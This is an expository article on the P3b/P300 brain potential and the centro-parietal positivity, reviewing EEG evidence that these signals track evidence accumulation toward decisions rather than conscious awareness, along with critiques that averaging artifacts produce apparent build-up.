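# The P3b and the centro-parietal positivity as signals of decision formation, and what this means for tests of machine consciousness

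## The brain signal and the idea of accumulating evidence

The P3b is a positive voltage that appears over the top and back of the head about 300 milliseconds or more after an event relevant to a person's task, such as a tone they are listening for. Sutton and colleagues first reported it in 1965, under the name P300, and thousands of studies have measured it since. Researchers disagree about what it indicates. Many consciousness researchers have treated it as evidence that the person has become aware of the event, while many decision researchers identify it with the centro-parietal positivity (CPP), a signal first described in 2012 that seems to grow while a person weighs evidence and stop growing once they have decided. The disagreement matters for machines because some proposed tests of whether an artificial system is conscious take their criteria from a theory that relied on the P3b.

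### From scalp voltage to event-related potential

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. These voltages come mostly from pyramidal cells in the cortex, whose electrical fields add up over thousands of neurons and reach the scalp without delay, according to *ERP CORE* (Kappenman, Farrens and colleagues, 2021), a free collection of standard EEG experiments and recordings. EEG therefore follows brain activity millisecond by millisecond, but it gives only a rough idea of where in the brain the activity arose.

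The response to any one event is small compared with everything else in the recording, so researchers usually cannot see it on a single trial (one presentation of a stimulus and what follows it). Instead, they present the event many times, cut out the stretch of EEG around each presentation, line the stretches up on the moment of the event and average them. Activity unrelated to the event is as likely to be positive as negative at any given instant, so it cancels out over many trials. The activity that recurs at the same delay every time remains, and is called the event-related potential, or ERP.

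The leftover noise shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. In a hypothetical case where unrelated activity swings by 20 microvolts and the response is 5 microvolts, the noise in the average is still 20/4 = 5 microvolts after 16 trials, as large as the response, but only 1 microvolt after 400 trials.

The usual way to evoke a P3b is the oddball task, in which rare targets appear among frequent standards. In the version that Kappenman and colleagues built, the letters A to E appear in random order, each on a fifth of trials. One letter is the target in each block, and participants press one button for it and another for any other letter. The target changes between blocks, so the same letter is a target in one block and a non-target in another. A difference between the average responses to targets and non-targets therefore cannot come from what the letters look like. The 40 young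 adults showed a larger positive voltage for targets than for non-targets, with the biggest difference at the midline over the parietal lobes, towards the back of the head. The target average was also noisier, as expected with a quarter as many trials.

*Updating P300* (Polich, 2007), a review of four decades of work, describes how researchers usually measure the component. Its amplitude is the difference between the average voltage just before the stimulus and the largest positive peak in a window after it, for example 250 to 500 milliseconds. Its latency is the time from the stimulus to that peak. Participants do not need to move; they can count the targets silently. The amplitude grows as targets become rarer and falls when a demanding second task takes up the person's attention.

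The effect of a target's rarity on the P3b depends partly on the time between targets. Targets that follow one another quickly evoke small responses, and the effect of probability disappears once six to eight seconds or more separate them. Targets that arrive at irregular moments with no standards in between evoke a response much like the one seen when standards are present. Polich favours the explanation that the P3b accompanies context updating, a revision of the brain's working model of its surroundings, but he concedes that how and why the brain produces the P3b is still unclear.

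A second wave, the P3a, is easy to confuse with the P3b. It appears when something unexpected and irrelevant interrupts the sequence, such as a dog's bark among tones, and it peaks earlier and further forward on the head. Polich describes an experiment in which 120 healthy young adults pressed a button for a circle 5.0 centimetres across and ignored circles of 4.5 centimetres, while a large checkerboard occasionally appeared as a distraction. The checkerboard evoked a P3a largest at the centre of the scalp, and the target circle evoked a P3b largest over the parietal electrodes. People whose P3b peaked later also tended to press later, but this relation was weak for the P3a. Damage to the frontal lobes reduces the P3a, while the P3b is still largest over the parietal electrodes, so the two waves depend at least partly on different brain tissue.

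### Two ways of lining up the trials

Averaging preserves only what happens at about the same time on every trial, relative to the event used to align the trials. Researchers align trials to the onset of the stimulus in a stimulus-locked average, and to the response, such as a button press, in a response-locked average.

Suppose a person presses a button 400, 600 and 800 milliseconds after the stimulus on three trials. On each trial, the EEG contains a bump 10 microvolts high and 200 milliseconds wide, centred on the press. When the trials are aligned to the stimulus, the bumps don't overlap, and their average is a low, broad swell that peaks at 3.3 microvolts and resembles none of the single trials. When the trials are aligned to the press, the bumps coincide and their average is a 10-microvolt peak. A response of the visual system that always came 100 milliseconds after the stimulus would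 instead be sharp in the stimulus-locked average and smeared in the response-locked one. Since the P3b tends to come later when people answer later, much of the argument about it depends on which alignment a study used.

### Deciding by accumulation

Interpreting the P3b as a decision signal relies on a mathematical account of decision-making. Gold and Shadlen (2007), in *The Neural Basis of Decision Making*, compare a decision to the work of a jury, which weighs what it hears over time and then commits to a verdict. They define evidence as information that bears on whether to accept a hypothesis. A strand of hair at a crime scene is evidence only if it supports or undermines the claim that a certain person was there. Likewise, the firing of a visual neuron is evidence only in relation to a question, such as whether some dots are moving left or right. The decision variable is the running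 total of this momentary evidence, together with any prior expectation and any stake in the outcome, and it lasts from the first relevant information to the choice. A decision rule determines when to stop. The simplest rule is a bound, a level of the decision variable at which deliberation ends and the decider commits.

For example, someone hands you a coin that lands heads with probability either 0.6 or 0.4, both equally likely beforehand, and you may toss it as often as you like before saying which kind it is. A head is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely from the first kind of coin as from the second, so each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first kind by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each head adds ln 1.5 = 0.405 to the log odds and each tail subtracts the same amount. The log odds, which start at zero, are the decision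 variable.

To be 95% sure, you need odds of 19 to 1, or log odds of ln 19 = 2.94. Dividing 2.94 by 0.405 gives 7.26, and since the lead of heads over tails is always a whole number, you need a lead of 8 in either direction. Only the lead matters, so eight heads in a row justify the same confidence as 58 heads and 50 tails.

At a lead of 8 the odds are 1.5 to the eighth power, about 25.6 to 1, so the rule gives the right answer about 96% of the time. (Accuracy would be exactly 95% at a lead of 7.26, but the lead is always a whole number.) If the coin favours heads, the lead grows by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per toss, which is called the drift rate. The process ends at +8 in 96% of cases and at −8 in the rest, so the average final lead is 7.4 and the process takes an average of 7.4/0.2 = 37 tosses. Gold and Shadlen use a slightly different pair, a fair coin and one that lands heads 60%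 of the time. For their pair, a head adds 0.182 and a tail takes away 0.223, with the same bounds at ln 19 for a 5% error rate. Statisticians call the procedure the sequential probability ratio test. No other procedure for this kind of problem reaches a given error rate with fewer observations on average.

If the coin is harder to read, with heads at 0.55 or 0.45, the lead grows by only 0.1 per toss on average, half as fast as before. Each toss is also weaker evidence, shifting the log odds by 0.20 instead of 0.405. To be 95% sure, you now need a lead of 15, which takes about 136 tosses on average. If you still stopped at a lead of 8, you would finish after about 53 tosses and be right only 83% of the time. Weaker evidence therefore makes decisions slower even when the bound stays the same, and also less accurate unless the decider waits for a larger lead.

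Sensory evidence arrives in something closer to a stream than a series of tosses. If the steps become ever smaller and more frequent, the random walk turns into the drift-diffusion model, whose equation is

dx = v dt + s dW

Here x is the decision variable, dx is its change over a very short time dt, v is the drift rate, and dW is a random change with mean zero and variance dt, scaled by the constant s. Without bounds, x would move by v on average over one second, with a standard deviation of s. The process stops when x reaches +a for one choice or −a for the other.

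If a decision variable starts midway between the bounds, its chance of ending at the bound that the evidence favours is 1/(1 + e^(−2va/s²)), and its average time to reach either bound is (a/v) tanh(va/s²). With s = 1, a = 1 and v = 1, this gives 88% correct in an average of 0.76 seconds. Halving the drift to 0.5 gives 73% in 0.92 seconds. Keeping the drift at 1 and moving the bounds out to 1.5 gives 95% in 1.36 seconds, so a more cautious person is more accurate but slower.

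A reaction time includes more than the time spent accumulating evidence. Riegner, Schwartzman and Reinagel (2026), in *Quantifying uncertainty in drift diffusion models of decision making under temporal dependence*, describe the standard model with four quantities: the bound, the drift rate, a starting point that may be nearer one bound than the other, and the non-decision time. The non-decision time is a fixed amount added for everything outside the accumulation. Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, divide it into the time the brain needs to encode the stimulus and the delay between reaching the bound and completing the movement, so in the model the decision ends before the movement is complete.

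Researchers estimate these quantities by finding the values that best reproduce a person's choices and reaction times. Most methods assume that the values stay constant from trial to trial. Riegner and colleagues, who applied their own method to rats doing a visual task, think real data often violate this assumption. Even a good fit shows only that people behave as if something like x were building up inside them.

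One has to look in the brain to find x itself. *The neural processes underlying perceptual decision making in humans* (Kelly and O'Connell, 2014) gives two properties that would identify the signal. It should rise faster when the evidence is stronger, and it should trigger the action when it reaches a fixed level. Researchers had already found such signals in recordings from single neurons in monkeys. The P3b, which had long been studied in a different field, was a candidate for the human version.

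### Conscious access and the global workspace

A content is consciously accessed when it becomes available for report, reasoning and the control of action. For example, if you see a striped pattern and can say that you saw it, or draw it, you have access to it (*The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex*). Much of what the eyes and ears take in affects the brain without becoming available in this way.

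According to global workspace theory, many specialised brain networks process information in parallel and unconsciously, and a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among them. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory, and Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed it into a theory of neurons. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, a paper from the theory's proponents, gives three conditions for a visual stimulus to become conscious. Neurons in the visual areas must represent it explicitly. That representation must be strong enough and last long enough to reach a second stage, a network that includes parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex. Activity must then "ignite", flaring up suddenly into a state that sustains itself across much of the brain and makes the content available everywhere at once.

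The P3b looked like the scalp signal that ignition would produce. According to *Are we ever aware of concepts?*, the theory puts the start of ignition at roughly 300 milliseconds after the stimulus, about when the P3b arrives. The P3b also appears for both sights and sounds and for many kinds of content, and *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* gives this as the reason for thinking it a general marker of access. Kelly and O'Connell recount that studies going back to 1971 had found a larger P3b when people detected a stimulus than when they missed the same one.

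Both readings can explain that last finding. Suppose a person is listening for a tone so faint that she hears it only half the time. When she hears it, she becomes aware of the tone and also decides to answer "yes" to the experimenter's question. When she misses it, she is not aware of it, and the evidence for "yes" never reaches a bound. The P3b is larger when she hears the tone, as both readings predict, even though the sound is the same on every trial.

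One way to separate awareness from decision is to let people perceive a stimulus without asking them to decide anything about it. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* did this, found signs of conscious access without a P300, and attributed the P300 to decision processes. That result depends on being able to tell that someone is aware of a stimulus without asking her, which is hard. In the many experiments where people do give an answer, it remains unclear whether the signal shows that a person is aware of something or that she has decided something.

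## The case that the P3b is a decision variable

The view that the P3b is a decision signal depends on the claims that the CPP is a decision variable and that the P3b and the CPP are the same signal. These claims need separate evidence. Most CPP experiments use slow, unusual stimuli that make the signal easy to see, while most of what researchers know about the P3b comes from sudden tones, letters and flashes. Someone could therefore accept that the CPP adds up evidence and still doubt that the P3b does.

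### What a decision variable has to do

A voltage could rise before a choice because the person is preparing to move a hand or growing more expectant as time passes, so the rise alone does not show that the voltage is a decision variable. The accumulation account makes more specific predictions. The signal should follow the running total of the evidence rather than its strength at each moment, climbing faster when the evidence is stronger and reaching a fixed level at the choice. It should peak early on trials where the person answers early, and fall short of the fixed level on trials where the person misses the stimulus.

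Researchers also require the CPP to appear whichever sense supplies the evidence and whatever movement, if any, the person uses to report the choice. Not every decision variable has to meet this requirement. Kelly and O'Connell count the build-up signals in monkeys as decision variables, even though those signals come from brain areas that plan the movement the animal answers with. But the P3b appears for both sights and sounds, and without any movement, so a signal that depended on one sense or on a button press could not be the P3b.

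The tests also require a separate measure of the evidence. In Kelly and O'Connell's view, a brain response used for this must change with the stimulus and also predict people's answers when the stimulus stays the same. The second condition is needed because the brain may register a feature without using it for the decision.

### A ring that slowly fades

Kelly, O'Connell and a colleague first described the CPP in 2012. In their experiments, participants watched a ring-shaped pattern that flickered continuously for four minutes at a time. Every few seconds its contrast fell gradually from 65% to 35% over 1.6 seconds, and participants pressed a button with the right hand as soon as they were certain that the ring was fading. Each person did eight blocks of 25 fades. The gaps between fades lasted 4, 7.2 or 10.4 seconds in random order, so participants couldn't predict when the next fade would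 begin.

The 19 people whose recordings were clean enough to use detected 98% of the fades, with an average reaction time of 1.31 seconds. A person's reaction times typically differed from their own average by about 0.6 seconds, and this variation makes it possible to test whether a signal follows reaction time.

The fade was gradual because a sudden stimulus sets off a burst of responses in the sensory areas, and these mix on the scalp with any signal from the decision. Without that burst, the researchers could see the CPP in a plain average of the trials, with no processing beyond subtracting the voltage before the fade.

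They recorded two other signals at the same time. The ring flickered 21.25 times a second, and the visual cortex responded at the same rhythm, more weakly as the contrast fell. The size of this response continuously tracked how strongly the brain was registering the contrast. It also passed the stricter test for evidence, because it predicted how soon people would press even though every fade was physically identical. The second signal was beta, a rhythm of 16 to 30 cycles a second that weakens over the motor cortex as a person prepares to move the opposite hand. Beta over the left side of the head therefore showed how close the right hand was to pressing.

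During the fade, the evidence and its running total grow differently. Contrast falls steadily by 18.75 percentage points a second, so the evidence, which is the size of the drop so far, doubles from 15 points at 0.8 seconds to 30 at 1.6 seconds. The running total grows with the square of the time (18.75t²/2), so it quadruples over the same interval, from 6 to 24. The CPP would rise in a straight line if it followed the evidence, but slowly at first and then ever more steeply if it followed the total.

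The CPP rose more and more steeply. The researchers took the 1.2 seconds before each press and tried to reproduce each person's CPP from the flicker response. The change in the flicker response at each moment accounted for 63% of the variance in the CPP on average, and its running sum accounted for 85%. For the beta signal, the figures were 53% and 67%. Any two smooth curves that change steadily in the second before a press will resemble each other, so the gap between 63% and 85% matters more than the 85% itself. The analysis also used averaged waveforms, and an average can rise smoothly even when the single trials do not.

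To check signal levels at the moment of choice, the researchers split each person's trials into fast, medium and slow thirds and lined up each third on the button press. The CPP reached about the same height in all three, although it took much longer to get there on slow trials. They also measured the voltage between 180 and 80 milliseconds before the press, in small groups of trials, and calculated how much it varied. Then they shuffled the reaction times among the trials and repeated the measurement using the shuffled times. If the height of the CPP were unrelated to the press, shuffling would make no difference. The CPP and the beta signal both varied less at the real times than at the shuffled ones, but the flicker response did not.

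The time at which the CPP peaked accounted for 90% of the variance in reaction time, against 85% for beta and 20% for the flicker response. The researchers pooled everyone's trials, sorted them by reaction time and averaged neighbouring trials before looking for peaks, and the share of variance explained kept growing as they averaged over larger groups. The 90% therefore describes how closely the typical CPP follows the typical press, and a single trial's EEG would predict the press less well. A brain response produced by the press would also peak at about the time of the press, so to show that the CPP reflects the decision, the researchers needed trials without a press and trials on which the evidence changed direction.

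### Misses, false alarms and an interruption

Another 11 people did a harder version, in which the fade lasted for one of five durations. They hardly ever noticed the shortest fades and nearly always noticed the longest. They caught fades of the middle duration about 53% of the time, which let the researchers compare hits and misses for the same stimulus. The size of the CPP on a single trial distinguished hits from misses better than chance more than 600 milliseconds before the average press. The CPP still rose on misses, but less than on hits, as expected if the evidence ends before the total reaches the bound. That rise is hard to explain if the CPP only accompanies a movement, since nobody moved on those trials.

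Sometimes people pressed when nothing had faded. The CPP grew before these false alarms too, as though random fluctuations in the visual signal had added up to enough for a "yes". But it was lower at the moment of a false alarm than at any correct detection, and lower for the hardest fades that people caught than for easier ones. The beta signal reached the same level every time. For the hard fades, the researchers suggested that the distance to the bound varies from trial to trial, so that people catch a weak fade only when the distance happens to be short. That is possible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. The CPP's height at the choice was constant across fast and slow answers, but not across easy and hard ones.

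On the evidence so far, the CPP might still track something that merely grows while people wait, such as a sense that a fade is due. To address this, the researchers showed 18 people a mix of ordinary fades and fades in which the contrast turned back towards its starting level for 450 milliseconds and then resumed its fall. Nothing else changed, and people questioned in pilot sessions had not noticed the interruption. Average reaction time rose from 1.47 to 1.91 seconds, a delay of 0.44 seconds, which is almost exactly the length of the interruption. People still caught 95% of these fades, about as many as before.

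The CPP and the beta signal both changed course when the evidence did. An average can show a bend that no single trial contains, for example if some people answered before the interruption took effect and others well after it. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only trials with reaction times close to the most common value for each kind of fade, and the bend became clearer. Of the 2012 results, this one gives the best reason to think that the CPP depends on evidence, because the researchers changed the evidence themselves partway through the decision and the signal changed with it.

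### Without the button, the ring or the task

The same 18 people also counted the fades silently and reported the total at the end of each block, with 97% accuracy. The CPP grew with the evidence and responded to the interruption much as it had when people pressed a button, but the beta signal no longer followed the evidence. The two signals had behaved almost identically when people pressed. The beta signal carried the decision only as part of a plan to move the hand, whereas the CPP did not depend on such a plan. Without a press, though, there is no visible moment of choice, so nobody can check whether the CPP reached its usual level when the person decided.

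To test a different sense, the researchers played a continuous tone whose loudness pulsed 40 times a second and asked people to listen for a gradual drop in volume. The auditory cortex produced its own response at 40 cycles a second, which shrank as the volume fell. The CPP had the same relation to reaction time as with the ring. It also appeared when people listened for the pulse to slow from 40 to 30 a second, and when the ring grew more vivid instead of fading. The flicker response rose when the ring grew more vivid and fell when it faded, while the CPP rose in both cases, though this comparison included only seven people. The CPP therefore tracks something like "evidence that the target is there", whichever physical change the target consists of.

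The signal also depended on the task. In one condition people ignored the ring and watched a small square at the centre of the screen, which occasionally doubled in width for a tenth of a second. The ring kept fading and the flicker response still registered each fade, but the CPP to the fades disappeared. People did this condition first, so that they would not already have learned to look out for fades. A decision variable should disappear here, because people no longer had to decide anything about the fades. A signal of awareness should also disappear if people who ignore a fade fail to notice it, so this condition does not distinguish between the two readings.

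### Stronger evidence and a faster climb

All the fades in the first version had the same strength, so the experiment could not show directly that stronger evidence makes the CPP climb faster. Kelly and O'Connell (2013), in *Internal and External Influences on the Rate of Sensory Evidence Accumulation*, used a standard stimulus from the monkey experiments, a cloud of randomly moving dots. From time to time some of the dots began to drift together to the left or right, and people pressed a button with the hand on that side. The proportion of dots that move together, called the coherence, sets the strength of the evidence. The dots were already moving before the drift began, so again nothing appeared suddenly.

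The CPP rose faster when the motion was more coherent. Its rate of rise therefore depended on the strength of the evidence, for which the fading-ring task had provided only suggestive evidence. When aligned to the button press, the CPP reached about the same height regardless of coherence. It stayed lower when people missed the weakest motion than when they detected it.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the viewer. Inattention or noise in the brain can weaken it, as a cluttered scene does, so Kelly and O'Connell studied both internal and external influences on the climb. The fading-ring experiment had already shown a sign of an internal influence. Before a fade began, while the contrast was constant, the flicker response still drifted up and down. When it happened to be low, the ring already looked slightly faded, which gave the decision a head start, and people pressed sooner.

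The two-choice task also let researchers compare the timing of the CPP with that of motor preparation. As a hand prepares to move, the EEG becomes slightly more negative on the opposite side of the head, and researchers use this difference to track the preparation. In their review, Kelly and O'Connell report that the CPP built up ahead of this motor signal. They infer that a general decision process feeds the motor system continuously, so that the hand is partly ready before the decision is complete.

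The CPP cannot itself be the decision variable of the drift-diffusion model, because that variable moves in opposite directions for the two choices, while the CPP rose for both leftward and rightward motion with the same scalp distribution. Kelly and O'Connell propose instead that two groups of neurons, one for each direction, collect evidence and race to a bound. If the two groups are intermingled in the same patch of cortex, scalp electrodes pick up activity from both and cannot separate it.

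In this race, a fixed bound need not produce a fixed voltage at the choice. Suppose the decision ends when either group reaches 10 units, and the scalp voltage reflects the sum of both groups. With strong motion, the losing group might have reached only 2 when the winner reaches 10, giving 12 in all. With weak motion, the loser might have reached 6, giving 16. The voltage at the choice would then be higher for harder decisions. For the CPP to end at one height, something must hold the loser back, for example inhibition from the winner. The scalp recordings alone do not show whether this happens.

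O'Connell and Kelly worked on both the ring and the dot experiments, so results from other researchers are especially useful. In *Detecting changes in dynamic and complex acoustic environments*, Boubenec, Lawlor and colleagues (2017) played people a stream of random tones and asked them to detect when some pitches became more likely, which happened at an unpredictable moment. In 18 listeners, a centro-parietal potential began to build after the change, and it rose more steeply when the change was larger. The potential over the auditory areas responded strongly when the sound began but not when it changed, so the centro-parietal slope was not simply the spread of a large sensory response.

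Boubenec and colleagues, however, found that the peak was higher for larger changes and lower when people had listened for longer before the change, which they interpret as a bound that shifts over time. Their experiment supports the link between slope and strength of evidence, but counts against a single level at which all decisions end.

### Where the signal comes from

The case that the CPP is a decision variable would be stronger if it came from a region that accumulates evidence in other animals. EEG alone cannot establish its source. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen, locates activity to within millimetres but is far too slow to track a signal that climbs for only a second. Wongtrakun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) combined the two methods in *The role of human intraparietal sulcus in evidence accumulation*, a preprint co-authored by O'Connell.

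Forty adults did a dot-motion task during EEG and again, at least a day later, in a scanner. In some runs they pressed a button when they saw the target motion, and in others they counted. The researchers measured the slope of each person's CPP between 400 and 50 milliseconds before the press, then looked for brain regions where activity in the scanner correlated with this slope across people. People with a shallower slope had more activity in part of the left intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe. This region is thought to correspond to the lateral intraparietal area in monkeys, where researchers made many of the single-neuron recordings of accumulation.

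A shallower slope should go with more fMRI activity because a signal that climbs to the same height at half the speed is active for twice as long. A triangle 1 unit high and 0.4 seconds wide has an area of 0.2, and one 0.8 seconds wide has an area of 0.4. Since the fMRI signal adds up activity over several seconds, the slower climb should produce the larger response. This argument assumes that the decision signal drops once it reaches the bound. Kelly and O'Connell point out that if the signal instead stays high until some fixed time after the stimulus, it reaches the bound sooner when the evidence is strong, stays there longer and should produce more fMRI activity. Wongtrakun and colleagues predicted the direction they found, which is in their favour, but their prediction depends on the signal dropping at the bound.

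They also fitted the drift-diffusion model to the answers people gave in the scanner. Activity in an overlapping part of the left intraparietal sulcus was higher when the estimated drift rate was lower. Reaction time correlated with activity across a wide network of frontal and parietal areas, so the two measures of accumulation were linked to a narrower region than reaction time was.

The location is uncertain for several reasons. Wongtrakun and colleagues estimated the drift rate separately for each person's fast, medium and slow responses, so the estimates partly reflect the reaction times. The link between the sulcus and the CPP slope held after the researchers confined the search to a region chosen in advance. In the counting runs, where no button press could confound the result, a link with the slope appeared only at a lenient statistical threshold, about 28 millimetres from the first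 location. Everyone also answered with the right hand, which the left side of the brain controls.

Other work suggests a different or wider source. Pisauro et al. (2017), in *Neural correlates of evidence accumulation during value-based decisions revealed via simultaneous EEG-fMRI*, recorded EEG and fMRI together while 21 people chose between pairs of snacks. According to *A unified neural account of contextual and individual differences in altruism*, this kind of recording traced the parietal accumulation signal to the posterior medial frontal cortex, an area further forward that may connect an option's value to choosing it.

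Wongtrakun and colleagues describe recordings from electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients, which showed build-up signals in prefrontal, parietal, temporal and insular areas. *Integrating computational modeling, neuroimaging, and neuromodulation to decompose perceptual decision-making*, a 2026 review, finds that studies repeatedly link the intraparietal sulcus to accumulation, but that some also link it to movement. The CPP may therefore be the sum of signals from several regions that accumulate together, including the intraparietal sulcus. This evidence about location concerns only the CPP, because nobody in these experiments compared its source with that of an ordinary P3b.

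### Whether the P3b is the CPP

The 2012 experiments included one direct comparison of the P300 and the CPP. When people watched the small square at the centre of the screen, its sudden growth evoked an ordinary P300, and the same people produced a CPP for the fading ring. Both signals were positive, peaked at about the time of the press and were largest over the same part of the scalp. People with a larger P300 also tended to have a larger CPP, with a correlation of 0.83.

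That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because people differ in skull thickness and cortical folding, which makes all of one person's brain potentials larger or smaller than another's. Two unrelated signals from neighbouring patches of cortex could therefore correlate strongly across people. It would help to know how well the CPP correlates with a third potential that nobody takes for a decision signal.

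Comparing the two signals within each person avoids the problem, and here the correspondence was weaker. Their scalp maps had an average correlation of 0.44, so one map accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the other. The researchers think this understates the likeness, since a sudden stimulus and a narrow spread of reaction times mix sensory and motor responses into the P300. They may well be right, but that would mean the P300 as most laboratories measure it contains the CPP along with other signals, which is a weaker claim than that the two are the same. In their review, Kelly and O'Connell themselves say that if the CPP is the P300, then the P300 reflects the formation of a decision.

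Similar shape and scalp location can't establish that the P300 is a decision variable, because that claim is about what the signal does. Twomey, Murphy and colleagues, again including Kelly and O'Connell, therefore ran the decision-variable tests on the P300 itself in *The classic P300 encodes a build-to-threshold decision variable* (2015). They used the kinds of sudden tones and visual targets that P300 researchers have always used. The P300 reached a consistent height just before the response. It rose more slowly when the target was harder to detect, and its rate of rise accounted for some of the variation in reaction time from trial to trial.

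Twomey and colleagues then fitted an accumulation model to the distribution of people's reaction times and simulated the voltage that the resulting decision variable would produce. The simulated traces matched the behaviour of the P300. This is better evidence than a fit to the EEG would have been, because the model's parameters were chosen without using the voltages, so the match could have failed. It shows that accumulation to a bound is sufficient to produce the waveform, but another process whose timing depends on the same decisions might produce it too. The sudden targets also bring back the mixture of sensory and motor responses that the gradual fade had removed, so the rise of the P300 is harder to interpret than that of the CPP.

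Older experiments had connected the P300 with choice. Rohrbaugh, Donchin and Eriksen (1974), in *Decision making and the P300 component of the cortical evoked response*, showed people two patterns in quick succession. The P300 was larger when people needed both patterns to choose an answer than when a predictable order turned the task into a simple reaction. *Decision-related cortical potentials during an auditory signal detection task* (1975) found that when people confidently reported a sound that had not occurred, the P300 was as large as for sounds detected with equal confidence. In the fading-ring experiment, false alarms had a smaller CPP than correct detections. This fits the 1975 result if people were less sure of their false alarms, but nobody asked them how sure they were. Kelly and O'Connell remark that the early findings fitted a decision variable well, but that researchers at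 the time did not connect them with the mathematics of accumulation and so never examined how fast the P300 rose or where it stopped.

The claim that the P3b is a decision variable would be more convincing if it also explained the best-known fact about the P3b, that it grows as targets become rarer. The 2012 experiments came with the proposal that a person's expectations set the starting level of the accumulation. In the letter task that Kappenman and colleagues built, the target appears on a fifth of trials, so the log odds of a target start at ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If the person answers once the odds in favour of one alternative reach 19 to 1, or 2.94 in log odds, the total must move 4.33 units to reach "target" but only 1.56 units to reach "not the target". A signal that measures this distance would be almost three times as large for targets, which matches at least the direction of the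 observed effect.

However, the proposal does not explain why the effect of rarity disappears when targets are far enough apart in time, as Polich reports, even though the odds of a target are the same. Expectation would have to depend on recent events or elapsed time as well as the overall odds, and in the simple version it depends only on the overall odds.

If the identity does hold, researchers will have to reconsider how they measure the P300. The usual measure, the height of the peak in a stimulus-locked average, shrinks when reaction times are more variable. Kelly and O'Connell warn that two groups can therefore differ in P300 amplitude even when their bounds are the same and only the spread of their reaction times differs. Laboratories have reported altered P300s in Alzheimer's disease, depression and attention-deficit disorder, among other conditions. Researchers would have to reanalyze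 those recordings with the trials aligned to the response before they could use them to learn anything about how patients decide.

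## Whether the build-up is real or a product of averaging

Aligning trials to the response keeps a decision signal sharp when reaction times vary, but it smears any activity that follows the stimulus at a fixed delay, and the smeared activity can look like a gradual build-up. Averaging can also turn sudden jumps that happen at different times on different trials into a slope. Most of the evidence that the CPP builds up comes from averages, because single-trial EEG is so noisy. The strength of that evidence therefore depends on how good the reasons are for thinking the slope exists on single trials too.

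### Ramps that no trial contains

Suppose the voltage on each trial stays at zero until the person suddenly makes up her mind, then jumps to 10 microvolts and stays there. On four trials, the jump comes 300, 400, 500 and 600 milliseconds after the stimulus. The stimulus-locked average is then 2.5 microvolts from 300 milliseconds, 5 from 400, 7.5 from 500 and 10 from 600. With hundreds of trials and jump times spread over the same range, these steps become a smooth climb. If stronger evidence brings the jumps closer together, at 300, 350, 400 and 450 milliseconds, the average climbs twice as fast. A decision variable should also climb faster when the evidence is stronger. Averaging the trials aligned to the response shows the jump only if it always comes at the same delay before the button press.

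Jumps and ramps differ in how much single trials vary. At 450 milliseconds, halfway up the climb, a true ramp would be at 5 microvolts on every trial, while a jumping signal would be at 0 on half the trials and 10 on the other half. The average is 5 either way, but the jumps add 25 to the variance. If unrelated activity has a standard deviation of 20 microvolts, the total variance would be 400 with ramps and 425 with jumps. An estimate of the variance from 400 trials is typically off by about 28, so an ordinary EEG experiment could easily miss the difference.

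A ramp can also come from a bump that has nothing to do with the decision. Suppose a bump peaks 400 milliseconds after the stimulus on every trial, taking 300 milliseconds to rise to 9 microvolts and 300 to fall back. The person presses the button at 500, 600, 700 and 800 milliseconds, so the bump peaks 100, 200, 300 and 400 milliseconds before the press. In the response-locked average, it becomes a low swell that climbs at half the speed of the single-trial bump, reaches only 6 microvolts and sinks again before the press. If the press has a brain response of its own, for example a second bump of the same shape centred on the press, the sinking disappears:

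| Milliseconds before the press | Fast trials (500 and 600), microvolts | Slow trials (700 and 800), microvolts | All four trials, microvolts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 300 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 200 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 9 |
| 100 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| 0 | 13.5 | 9 | 11.25 |

The average of all four trials climbs steadily until the press, although every trial contains the same two bumps. The fast trials climb more steeply, and the slow trials are already higher 400 milliseconds before the press. Researchers have taken both patterns as signs of accumulation. This mixing of responses to events close together in time is called component overlap.

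Longer reaction times reveal the overlap. If the person takes 1.7 seconds to answer, the first bump peaks 1.3 seconds before the press and no longer overlaps with the second. An accumulating signal would still peak at the press.

### A peak that moved with reaction time

Frömer, Nassar and colleagues (2024), in *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals*, argue that component overlap produced much of the published evidence for a climbing CPP. They came to this view while studying whether the brain's reaction to liking a set of options is separate from the process of choosing among them. Thirty-nine people rated consumer goods from 0 to 10 and then chose between pairs of them. Participants had up to 4 seconds for each choice and a chance of winning an item they chose. Afterwards they rated how much they had liked each pair, how anxious the choice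 had made them and how confident they were in it.

Liking and choosing produced separate signals. A positive voltage over the parietal electrodes was larger when people liked the pair as a whole. It was time-locked to the appearance of the pair rather than to the press, and it peaked about 710 milliseconds after the pair appeared. Activity related to the difficulty of the choice was time-locked to the press, so it was a candidate for the accumulating signal.

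That activity did not behave as an accumulator should. If activity climbs steadily to a fixed bound, it should be higher on slow trials than on fast ones at any given moment before the press. Half a second before the press, for example, a one-second climb is halfway up and a two-second climb is three quarters of the way up. But between 700 and 200 milliseconds before the press, the CPP was larger on fast trials than on slow ones. It also peaked more than half a second before the press, and even earlier on slow trials.

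When Frömer and colleagues sorted single trials by reaction time, they saw a positive response on all trials about 350 milliseconds after the pair appeared. The longer the reaction time, the earlier this response came relative to the press, and the peak of the average moved earlier with it. A bound that varies with difficulty or elapsed time cannot explain this, because the signal would still peak when the person answered.

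They then kept only the trials on which people answered within 1.25 seconds, the time limit in Pisauro et al.'s experiment on snack choices. The peak moved closer to the press, and slower trials now had the larger voltage up to half a second before it, as in the published CPP results. The same recordings therefore supported accumulation when reaction times were short and contradicted it when they were long. The moving peaks appeared again in a second experiment with another 39 people, in which the two items alternated at the centre of the screen.

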